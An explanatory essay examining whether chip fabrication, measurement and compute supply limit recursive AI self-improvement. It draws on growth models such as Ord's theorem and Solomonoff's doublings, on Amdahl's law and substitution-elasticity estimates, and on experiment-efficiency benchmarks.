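# Physical fabrication and measurement as limits on self-improving AI

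## The feedback loop and its physical steps

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. Researchers have discussed it since the 1960s, for most of that time as speculation, but some of it is now routine. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, reports in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. People at the company still choose which problems to work on.

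If self-improving AI makes AI progress much faster than it was under human research, the result is an intelligence explosion. Many things could prevent or slow one, including regulation, a shortage of good ideas and hardware. AI models run on chips, and a factory has to make, measure and test a better chip before anyone can use it. The time these steps take could limit how fast AI capability compounds.

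### Good's argument and the step it skips

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

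Good's conclusion depends on the process repeating, which he left implicit. Ord (2026) makes the repetition explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where one AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. Creating a system involves both designing and building it, but Good's premises are only about designing. A design is a description, such as a file or a stack of drawings, and it can't design the next system until physical hardware runs it. Every turn of the loop therefore contains a building step, and Good gave no reason to expect that step to be quick.

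Leaving out building time doesn't refute Good's argument. The omission would hardly matter if building took an afternoon, but if it took four years, ten turns of the loop would take forty years, however brilliant the designs. Ord calls the time for one full turn the "generation time" and centres a mathematical treatment on it.

Later writers continued to emphasize design. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) imagines a future in which hardware progress levels off and no runaway occurs because people fail to automate the design work behind further hardware improvements. He doesn't discuss whether anyone could build the designs fast enough in this scenario.

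*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also points out that even full automation of AI research need not produce an explosion, because new ideas may get harder to find or a shortage of some input may hold back progress. The paper's rough calculation is that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it seems to be strengthening.

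### Three loops

AI can improve in several ways, some of which involve far more building than others. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and the techniques for getting more out of a trained model. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print circuit patterns with light. The same number of factories then produces better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and so produce more chips, with automation extending back to the mining of raw materials.

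The essay gives each loop a typical delay and a ceiling. The ceilings are measured in effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

| Loop | Main delay in each turn | Estimated room for growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new leading model | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months to bring new technology into factories and print a stock of chips | About 6 orders of magnitude |
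| Chip production | Years to build new fabs (chip factories) | About 5 orders of magnitude |

Each row covers a range of cases. Fine-tuning an existing model takes much less time than training a new one. A new chip design can often go straight into an existing factory, whereas an improvement to a printing machine must wait until ASML builds the machine and a chipmaker installs it. Forethought classes chip technology as "virtual" because AI would do only the cognitive work. That label is less accurate for the research as a whole, since the same essay notes that experiments in hardware research must take place in the physical world.

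The ceilings are very rough estimates. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a research note by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), explains how they were derived. For software, the note starts from human learning, which it puts at about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations over a lifetime. Its guess is that a coming generation of AI will take about 10²⁹ operations to train, so matching human efficiency would gain five orders of magnitude. Better data than people get and better learning algorithms than the brain has might add another four to twelve. The total is nine to seventeen orders of magnitude, a range whose ends differ by a factor of a hundred million. The midpoint is thirteen, though the later essay uses twelve in its table and thirteen in its summary.

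The ceiling for chip technology is better established because it comes from physics. Davidson and colleagues measure it in operations per joule. Present chips perform about 10¹³. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy an irreversible computer needs to erase one bit, would allow roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ if each operation erases about ten bits. That leaves room for about six and a half orders of magnitude of improvement, but only about two are possible with the current way of making chips. The rest would need a different kind of device, which someone would have to invent and then learn to manufacture.

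The authors base their estimate of the limit on chip production on the energy available to run the chips. By their figures, AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share might grow a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth might increase the total energy that the economy captures about 3,000-fold, so the energy available to AI chips might grow about 300,000-fold. Capturing all the sun's output from space would add nine more orders of magnitude. This is an estimate of how many chips the planet could power, and it does not cover how quickly anyone could make them.

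If these numbers are roughly right, about half of the total room for growth lies in software, where the delays are shortest, so much depends on how far the software loop can run on its own. Forethought gives about even odds that software alone could sustain accelerating progress once AI has automated the research. In one of the essay's scenarios, software gains six orders of magnitude or more, largely within months, and the resulting AI is good enough to cut the delays in the two hardware loops before a slowdown becomes noticeable. In another, the software loop stops making gains after about three orders of magnitude, and further progress has to wait for chips.

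Forethought also has a general reply to the worry that the slowest component will set the pace. It argues that the parts with short delays get automated first, which produces better AI, which then finds ways to shorten the long delays. This is reasonable, but it assumes that better AI can shorten the long delays.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) assumes in its main scenarios that physical infrastructure expands as quickly as the software requires. It then relaxes this assumption in an example where going from human-level to far superhuman AI takes a hundred times more computing power, and the effective supply grows at a rate of 0.25 a year. With no spare capacity at the start, that increase alone would take about eighteen years. The inputs are invented, so this is not a forecast, but it shows how hardware could hold back a fast software loop.

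### From design to data centre

The steps in the hardware loops are easiest to see by following one AI chip. Its designers decide what the chip should do, turn that into an abstract model of the circuit, and use specialised software to translate the model into a physical layout. They design for one manufacturing process, using data about it from the fab. They also simulate the design and check it repeatedly. The design work takes a year or longer for a leading AI chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the AI policy think tank IAPS.

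The layout then goes onto photomasks, plates that each hold the pattern for one printing step, like a stencil. The mask pattern often looks different from the circuit it will print because engineers deform it to compensate for optical and chemical effects that distort the image. Li (2023) explains in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* that they work out the deformation by combining algorithms with data from the printing machines and from test wafers. Even this fairly abstract design step therefore draws on earlier physical trials.

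Fabrication is the physical making of a part or chip to a specified form. For a chip, it starts with a wafer, a thin disc of extremely pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. Machines lay a film of material on the wafer and coat it with a light-sensitive chemical called resist. A lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto the resist, a developer washes part of the resist away, and an etching machine removes the film wherever the resist is gone. Other machines fire ions into the silicon to change how it conducts, or polish the surface flat. The process then repeats for the next layer. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and the layers have to line up with nanometre precision. A speck of dust can ruin the chip, so robots carry the wafers between machines in air about 10,000 times cleaner than the air outside.

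Metrology is the science and practice of measurement, and in a chip fab it mostly concerns very small dimensions and defects. Instruments check wafers between steps so that engineers can catch a fault before they spend weeks more processing a spoiled wafer. NIST, the US government's standards institute, reported after a series of industry workshops in 2022 that metrology plays a key role in up to half of the steps in chip manufacturing.

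After the last layer, the wafer typically goes to a different plant for packaging, which cuts it into separate chips, tests them and throws out the failures. The packaging plant mounts each AI processor beside stacks of fast memory on a shared base with very dense wiring, then tests the assembly again at extreme temperatures and voltages. The chip then goes onto a board, the board into a server, and the server into a rack in a data centre. The new chip can't help train an AI system that might design a better one until these steps are finished.

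### Latency, throughput and bottlenecks

The speed of such a chain can mean its latency, which is how long one item or experiment takes from start to finish, or its throughput, which is how many items or experiments it finishes per unit of time.

If a bakery's oven holds twenty loaves and each loaf needs forty minutes, the bakery can make thirty loaves an hour. A second oven raises that to sixty, but each loaf still takes forty minutes. The same is true of computer networks, as TidBITS's *Bandwidth and Latency* explains: adding more slow-responding links side by side lets the network carry more data but doesn't make it respond faster.

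For a bakery that just wants to sell bread, throughput matters most. A baker who is trying to improve the recipe, and who tastes each batch before deciding what to change, is also limited by how long a batch takes. If a batch takes forty minutes, an eight-hour day has room for twelve in a row, with one oven or with fifty. With fifty ovens the baker can try fifty variations at once, and may learn in one round what would otherwise have taken several, but the best thing to try in the second round still depends on how the first round tasted. Recursive self-improvement is more like improving the recipe than selling bread, since each generation of AI is supposed to build on the one before.

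Queues complicate this in real factories. If loaves are waiting because the oven is full, a second oven reduces the total time for the last loaf in line. Spending more can eliminate the wait, but each loaf still needs forty minutes in the oven.

A bottleneck is the input or step that limits total output when the others are plentiful, and it can shift from one input to another. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a recent example. An AI chip needs a processor, fast memory and advanced packaging. In late 2024 and early 2025, packaging was the bottleneck, and the four leading American designers of AI chips were using nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the bottleneck. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and advanced processor manufacturing to become a more serious limit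 over the next few years. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for one memory maker's new production lines, including the lithography machines, but the lines must be built before they can add to supply.

Anthropic says the pace of chip fabrication could hold AI back even where intelligence does not, but it considers a stall unlikely, partly because none of the capability trends it measures has slowed yet. This is evidence against a stall so far, but weaker evidence about what happens if AI research speeds up several times over and chip production does not, because those trends ran alongside a rapidly growing supply of chips.

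For each step between one AI system and the next, we can ask whether more intelligence would shorten it, whether more money would add capacity, or whether neither would change it. Circuit design is mostly thought and computation, so a better designer may well finish sooner. Printing more wafers a month is mostly a matter of money, though a new fab takes years to build. Steps in which a material needs a certain time to change, such as etching a film or heating a wafer, are harder to speed up. With more money, a fab can add a second machine, but each wafer still takes as long to process. More intelligence can't speed up a fixed recipe either, but it might lead to a recipe that takes less time or skips the step. Someone then has to test the new recipe on real wafers, at the speed of existing equipment. Much of the disagreement is about how many such trials a much better AI would still need and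 how long each would take.

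## Growth models with a minimum time per cycle

Most mathematical models of recursive self-improvement leave out building time, as Good did. They treat capability as a quantity that rises smoothly, and relate its speed of increase to the level it has already reached. The standard equation is

dA/dt = k·Aʳ

where A is some measure of an AI system's capability, dA/dt is how fast A is rising, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The power r describes how strongly existing capability feeds into further improvement. If r is 0, there is no feedback and A grows by the same amount every year. If r is 1, doubling A also doubles the speed of improvement. That gives ordinary exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long.

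When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose r is 2 and A takes six months to go from 1 to 2. Going from 2 to 4 is twice as far, but A is now growing four times as fast, so it takes three months. The next doubling takes six weeks, and so on. This infinite series of times adds up to twelve months, so A passes every finite level before month twelve, where its graph has a vertical asymptote. Mathematicians call this a singularity.

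Any power above 1 produces a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Moravec was surprised that a power of 2 did so, and then found that powers barely above 1 do too, only later. With a power of 1.1, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings take only about fifteen times as long as the first.

Ord shows how recent models derive the condition for r to be above 1 in AI research from a standard economic account of innovation. In these models, A is computational efficiency, so doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. The extra researchers add less than they otherwise would because they partly duplicate each other's work and because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The power is then 1 + λ − β, where λ is 1 if there is no duplication and less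 otherwise, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The models have a singularity whenever λ is larger than β. This version holds the stock of chips fixed, and economists have separate models for a physical input that research labour can't easily replace.

Hardly anyone who uses these equations expects a real quantity to become infinite. Some economists have therefore ruled out equations with singularities, but Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, thinks this goes too far, because a model can fit well for a long time before something it leaves out becomes important. For example, several researchers found that world population followed a curve heading for infinity at a finite date, but it has departed from that curve since 1970. Sandberg describes a later version of the model that removes the singularity by allowing for the limits of human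 reproduction, since people take years to grow up however good their technology is.

### Ord's theorem

AI systems take time to produce. Ord corrects the standard equation by counting each turn of the feedback loop separately and recording how much capability it adds and how long it takes. He compares the process to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to travel back to the microphone. People hear a continuous howl because the steps are so short. In AI development a step can last months or years, so a smooth curve is a worse approximation.

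In the example with r equal to 2, the smooth equation reaches infinity after one year. Suppose instead that improvements arrive once a year and each adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over the first five years. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability never reaches infinity, because only finitely many improvements arrive before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

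To get a singularity, the turns themselves have to get shorter. Ord's theorem says that capability has a singularity if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the turns, infinitely many of them, add up to a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how anyone completes infinitely many steps.
- Capability eventually passes every finite level if the loop keeps turning. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

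Both conditions are necessary. If the turn lengths have an infinite sum, only finitely many turns finish before any given date, so capability is still finite then. If capability has a ceiling, even infinitely many turns can't raise it above that ceiling. The conditions are also sufficient. If the turn lengths have a finite sum and capability has no ceiling, then for any level, some turn takes capability past it, and that turn ends before the date when the total time is up. Capability therefore passes every level before that date.

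Infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time only if the cycle time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the first cycle takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit. About 12,000 cycles fit into the first ten years and about 270 million into the first twenty, but the number completed by any date is finite. If the nth cycle instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, the total time is finite.

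Ord uses two examples to show how sharp the threshold is. In the first, the nth turn takes time proportional to 1/n, and there is no singularity even though each turn multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current value. In the second, the nth turn takes time proportional to 1/n^1.01, and there is a singularity even though that turn adds only 1/n to capability.

Whether a growth model has a singularity tells us little about how fast it grows. Suppose the first turn takes a year in both examples, and the first example starts at 1. The first example has no singularity, but its capability has 620 digits after four turns, just over two years in. The second reaches infinity after about a hundred years, and its capability rises by less than 70 in the first fifty.

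Real laboratories don't improve in discrete generations, since staff and AI systems add small improvements all the time and many projects overlap. Ord also considers a smooth model in which the current rate of improvement depends on capability a fixed time earlier. This model has no singularity either, because growth during any period as long as the delay depends only on levels the system had already reached, which were finite. The result therefore depends on the delay and doesn't require discrete generations.

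### Solomonoff's doublings, with and without a floor

The classic model of a shrinking cycle comes from Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Solomonoff observes that the cost of computing was halving about every four years, and imagines machines joining the community of computer scientists who make this happen. In his first equation, the community grows at a rate equal to yearly spending on AI multiplied by computing power per dollar. In the second, computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community.

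Together the equations reach infinity in a little over four and a half years at the highest level of spending he considers. With a tenth of that spending they take about eleven years, and with a hundredth a little over twenty-one, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the time only about five times longer. The equations include no building time, and money becomes working computers immediately.

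Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, so he didn't take this one literally. He thought the likely weak point was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling. That fall had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he admitted that he had only faith based on past performance that more would be discovered. He still thought it very likely that the research community would grow a hundredfold in eleven years.

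Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, credits Solomonoff with the argument and quotes a simpler, better-known version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, published in 1996 and later stopped endorsing. In this version, computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as the researchers experience it. Once the researchers are AI systems running on those computers, each doubling also makes them think twice as fast. The first doubling takes 24 months, the next 12, then 6, then 3, and so on. These intervals add up to 48 months, at which point there is a singularity.

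The exact halving isn't necessary. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed. He called this assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He found that the model still produces a singularity if total computing power grows only as the square of knowledge, but not if it grows in proportion to knowledge.

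The same contrast appears in cycle times. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the cycles last 24 months, 6 months, about 2.7 months and so on, and their total stays below 40 months. If it is only n times as fast, they last 24, 12, 8 and 6 months and so on, and the total grows without limit. Speed has to grow only slightly faster than n for the total to be finite. Moravec's refinement makes a singularity possible with much slower progress than Solomonoff assumed, but cycle times still have to shrink towards zero.

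That is hard to believe for hardware, because the twentieth doubling in the halving sequence takes about two minutes. In that time, someone would have to design, manufacture, test and install a new generation of chips.

Suppose instead that no cycle can take less than three months. The first four doublings are unaffected and end at month 45. The fifth would have taken six weeks but now takes three months, so by month 48 there have been five doublings and computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. After that there are four doublings a year, which is 16-fold annual growth. The result depends heavily on where the floor is:

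| Shortest possible cycle | Gain by month 48 | Yearly growth from then on | Time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | Unlimited | None defined | Just under 4 years |
| 1 month | 64-fold | 4,096-fold | About 5 years |
| 3 months | 32-fold | 16-fold | About 8 years |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 2-fold | 21 years |
| 24 months (no speed-up) | 4-fold | 1.4-fold | 40 years |

This model assumes that the minimum cycle time has no effect until a cycle reaches it. A fixed physical step would slow growth earlier. Suppose the first 24-month cycle consists of 21 months of thinking, which faster computers shorten, and three months of fabrication and testing, which they don't. The cycles then last 24 months, 13.5, 8.25, 5.6 and so on, approaching three. Only three doublings finish by month 48, for an 8-fold gain, and the fifth ends in month 56. Growth still approaches 16-fold a year, but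 it takes longer.

### Generation time and doubling time

In Solomonoff's sequence, each turn of the loop doubles computing speed, so the generation time and the doubling time are the same. In general they differ, because doubling time depends on both how long a turn takes and how much it increases capability. As Ord points out, a loop that doubles capability every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds, even though their generation times differ.

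Confusing doubling time with generation time can make a singularity seem to be coming when it isn't. In the example with one turn a year, where capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, the doubling time falls from 12 months to about 7.6, then 4.3, then 2.2. No singularity can occur, because the generation time stays at one year, but someone who plotted the doubling times might well conclude that they would soon reach zero.

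Ord gives a similar warning about growth rates. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, the standard equation would suggest a singularity. But if the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential and still never reach a singularity. This kind of growth is rare in smooth models because it needs just the right equation, but Ord argues that it becomes the default when each cycle takes a minimum amount of time.

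*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for recursive self-improvement, also notes that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next one arrive sooner. It recommends studying how long each improvement takes, along with the size of the gains and the resources they use.

### Phases of an explosion

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. What a floor does to growth depends on how much each turn achieves. If every turn adds the same amount, growth settles into a straight line. If every turn multiplies capability by the same factor, which Ord finds quite plausible, growth settles into an exponential. In that case he expects an intelligence explosion to have four phases:

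1. Human researchers drive progress, and capability grows exponentially at roughly the pace they set.
2. AI takes over more of the research and generation times fall. The growth rate itself rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generation times reach their floor. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher, machine-driven rate.
4. Capability approaches some upper limit, and the curve flattens into a plateau.

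In the example with a three-month floor, the second phase ends around month 45. Forethought's rough ceiling for chip technology is six orders of magnitude, or about twenty doublings. If that limit applied here and growth kept its pace until reaching it, the plateau would begin around month 93. Without a floor, growth would reach the same limit by month 48.

The shape of these phases depends partly on how we measure progress. Chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line on the Elo rating scale, but the same progress is exponential if we measure the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord shows that the test for a singularity is less sensitive to the choice of measure, because when a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. In Solomonoff's example, computing speed doubles, but a computer that is 32 times as fast isn't 32 times as intelligent in any agreed sense.

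### How much a floor rules out

A minimum generation time rules out a singularity, but progress can still be fast. The three-month minimum in the example allows an eightfold speed-up. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year, along with many of the dangers of an explosion. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he still finds one credible.

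A minimum time per cycle hardly matters if it is short enough. Compared with having no minimum, a one-day minimum delays the millionfold gain by about nine days, while a three-month minimum delays it by nearly four years. Any physical process almost certainly has some minimum, but knowing this is of little use without an estimate of how long it is.

There are also many loops, each with its own minimum time per cycle. Ord puts this at seconds for an AI system that redesigns its scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions), months for better ways of training a model, and decades for a successor to EUV, the kind of lithography that prints the finest chip layers. He argues that the fastest loops soon run out of gains if nothing else changes. An unchanging model that keeps rewriting its scaffold would probably find some improvements and then stall.

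This is plausible for scaffolds but less clear for the software loop as a whole, which can run many times during one hardware cycle. If new hardware takes four years and new software three months, sixteen software cycles fit inside one hardware cycle. If each software cycle doubled capability, the total gain would be 65,536-fold before the new hardware arrived, and the minimum time per hardware cycle would be almost irrelevant. If the first cycle brought one doubling, the second half a doubling, the third a quarter and so on, the total gain would never exceed 4-fold, and further progress would have to wait for the new hardware. Ord's theorem applies in both cases, but it doesn't establish which is closer to the truth.

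The model also doesn't determine how high any of these floors is. Ord expects a floor because he judges that every loop has some minimum time, and he allows that AI might first cut each generation time by a substantial factor. Watching the growth curve wouldn't reveal a floor in advance. In Solomonoff's example, the versions with a three-month floor and with no floor are identical for the first 45 months. To tell them apart before then, someone would have to examine the individual steps in the cycle and find out which ones can still get shorter.

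Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for the two main stages of training a model. That would help with the software loop. The hardware loops depend mostly on other companies' factories, so chipmakers and their equipment suppliers would have to report the generation times for those.

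## Economic models with a scarce physical input

Suppose a company takes two years to develop a new chip, one year for design and one for making and testing prototypes. Even if AI made the design work instantaneous, development would still take a year, so speeding up design alone can't make development more than twice as fast.

This is an example of Amdahl's law. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. If steps that took a fraction p of the original time become s times as fast, and the rest don't change, the whole process becomes

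1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. With p at one half and s at 1,000, that is 1.998. With p at 0.9 it is 9.9, and it can never exceed 10.

The law assumes the company still does everything it did before. In practice, if design took almost no time, the company would probably simulate more and build fewer prototypes, which would shorten the second year too. How much a scarce step limits the whole process depends on how far something abundant can replace it.

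### Replacing equipment with thought

Economists describe this with a production function. Let L be the amount of cognitive labour in research, K the amount of physical inputs such as equipment and materials, and F the research effort that results, all measured relative to today. The most common form is

F = ((1 − γ)·L^ρ + γ·K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on physical inputs and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is near zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. A fixed supply of one input caps output when σ is below 1, but not when σ is above 1.

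When the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, F = L^(1−γ) · K^γ. Output again has no ceiling, though each extra unit of labour adds less than the last. When the elasticity is 0.5, the formula becomes 1/((1 − γ)/L + γ/K), which is Amdahl's law again, with the weight on labour in place of p.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses a Cobb-Douglas function with an exponent of 0.7 on cognitive labour. If AI increases cognitive labour 1,000-fold while physical inputs stay fixed, research effort rises by a factor of 1,000^0.7, or about 126. If the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs is instead 0.5, with equal weights on each, research effort rises less than twofold.

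MacAskill and Moorhouse take the 0.7 from US data in which labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development. This sounds like evidence for the optimistic case, but it fits the pessimistic one equally well. In all three versions below, cognitive labour gets 70% of spending today and physical inputs never increase:

| Increase in cognitive labour | Research effort, elasticity 1 | Research effort, elasticity 0.9 | Research effort, elasticity 0.5 |
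|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.62-fold | 1.62-fold | 1.54-fold |
| 10-fold | 5.0-fold | 4.7-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 126-fold | 69-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | About 51,000-fold | 3.3-fold |

Cunningham and colleagues show why the spending share can't distinguish these cases. If a firm minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of that input. A 70% share therefore means that 1% more labour would produce about 0.7% more research. This is true today in every column of the table, but it doesn't determine how much another 1% would add once labour is a thousand times as plentiful. Labour's share of spending would then still be 70% with an elasticity of 1, but only about 0.2% with an elasticity of 0.5.

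The table also shows that it matters how far the elasticity is below 1. At 0.9, the ceiling is so high that it would hardly affect the first thousandfold increase in labour.

The choice of elasticity strongly affects MacAskill and Moorhouse's main conclusion, that a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not. Their simple model requires cognitive research effort to grow about 1,000-fold over the decade, which they raise to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment. Their conservative scenario has it growing about ten-million-fold, far more than either requirement. But if the elasticity is 0.5 and physical inputs stay fixed, overall research effort can rise at most 3.3-fold. By their own formula for duplicated work, progress would then be at most about 2.5 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require at least 6.5 times as much physical input, even with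 unlimited AI researchers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect physical inputs to stay fixed, because abundant AI labour would create strong incentives to invest in more equipment and to get more out of each experiment. They also point out that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while slower fields lag. This point supports their argument about technology in general more than it would an argument about chips, which improve only if the fields involved in making them advance.

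In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse test a less favourable formula, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which AI researchers first do the work that can run in parallel and then increasingly have to wait for experiments that must happen one after another. Under this formula, a ten-million-fold increase in researchers makes progress about 13 times as fast, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They accept that this makes the case for a tenfold speed-up much less clear.

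### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

Physical inputs matter even if AI improves only its own software. A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model with it to see whether it works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model, and the other 10% to final training runs.

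Those experiments need chips, and so do the AI systems that design the experiments. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, but the added researchers' experiments must run on those chips too. The supply of chips can therefore limit a cycle of software improvement even when it involves no new factories.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for a singularity when the stock of chips is fixed. If labour can easily replace experiments (an elasticity above 1), λ must be larger than β, as in Ord's derivation. This means that ideas mustn't get harder to find too quickly. If the elasticity is exactly 1, extra labour counts only in proportion to its share, so with a 70% share, 0.7λ would have to be larger than β.

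If the elasticity of substitution between compute and cognitive labor is below 1, a fixed supply of chips eventually limits research effort. Software progress can then explode only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find that condition implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

They estimate the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of four AI companies: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. For each observation, they collect or estimate staff numbers, the average wage, the price of computing and the amount of computing used for research. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade. A company that can easily replace labour with computing should have responded by using much more computing per employee, and the size of the response gives the elasticity.

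In the baseline version, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is 2.58, meaning that companies used about 2.6% more computing per employee when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of computing. On this estimate, the two are strong substitutes, and a lack of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then change one assumption. An experiment on a tiny model may not show what will work in a leading one, so the input that matters may be the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers without adding frontier-scale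 experiments achieves nothing.

It is hard to choose between these results. Controlling for the size of the largest training runs completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if computing alone were the right input. This counts against the baseline, but the frontier version has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used one third as much computing for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This effectively assumes that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make their estimate badly wrong. The 90% figure for OpenAI in the same year suggests a very different ratio. Using the wrong ratio would affect the estimated elasticity only if the true ratio changed over the decade.

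The baseline estimate is also fragile. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, and calculating the price of computing differently lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold that determines whether an explosion is possible. Computing also got cheaper while wages rose and models grew, so it is hard to tell from 27 observations which change caused which.

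Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. They propose an experiment in which AI companies would give research teams random amounts of labour and computing, but this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

### Choosing better experiments

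AI might also get around a shortage of computing by choosing its experiments better. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI systems do this on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. Each system proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. This coding agent was the same in every run. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one NVIDIA H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to do the same tasks with the same coding agent, and compared each AI system with the best expert attempt on each task.

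Claude Opus 5.5 did best, using experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half as much time on the chip to reach the same score. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

This is good evidence that thought can reduce the need for computing, but it doesn't measure the elasticity of substitution. The elasticity describes what happens when a company adds more researchers of the same quality. Better judgment instead makes every hour of computing more productive, as if the company had more chips. Doubling the efficiency of experiments would therefore help even if the elasticity were zero. Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate could be right about today's researchers and still be a poor guide to much better ones, if their judgment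 keeps improving.

One of Jaffe and Sherburn's side experiments comes closer to testing substitution directly. They made the older Claude Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) or the current experiment had finished. It used computing about 1.4 times as efficiently, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. The total cost of a run rose by 53%.

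They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing the results. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess, which just repeats the previous score, and the error that noise makes unavoidable. At the current rate, models would close 90% of the gap by late 2030.

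There are several reasons not to apply the 2.3 directly to leading AI companies. The tasks fit on one chip and have quick, reliable scoring, so they don't test whether some questions can be settled only at frontier scale, the issue that divides Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. The quality of the final results has also improved much more steadily than efficiency, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration. None of the 540 final submissions Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, and the models did well by tuning, combining and modifying known methods.

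However, each attempt cost about $280 for Opus 5.5 and about $9,100 for the experts, so a company could afford to give the model far more reasoning time.

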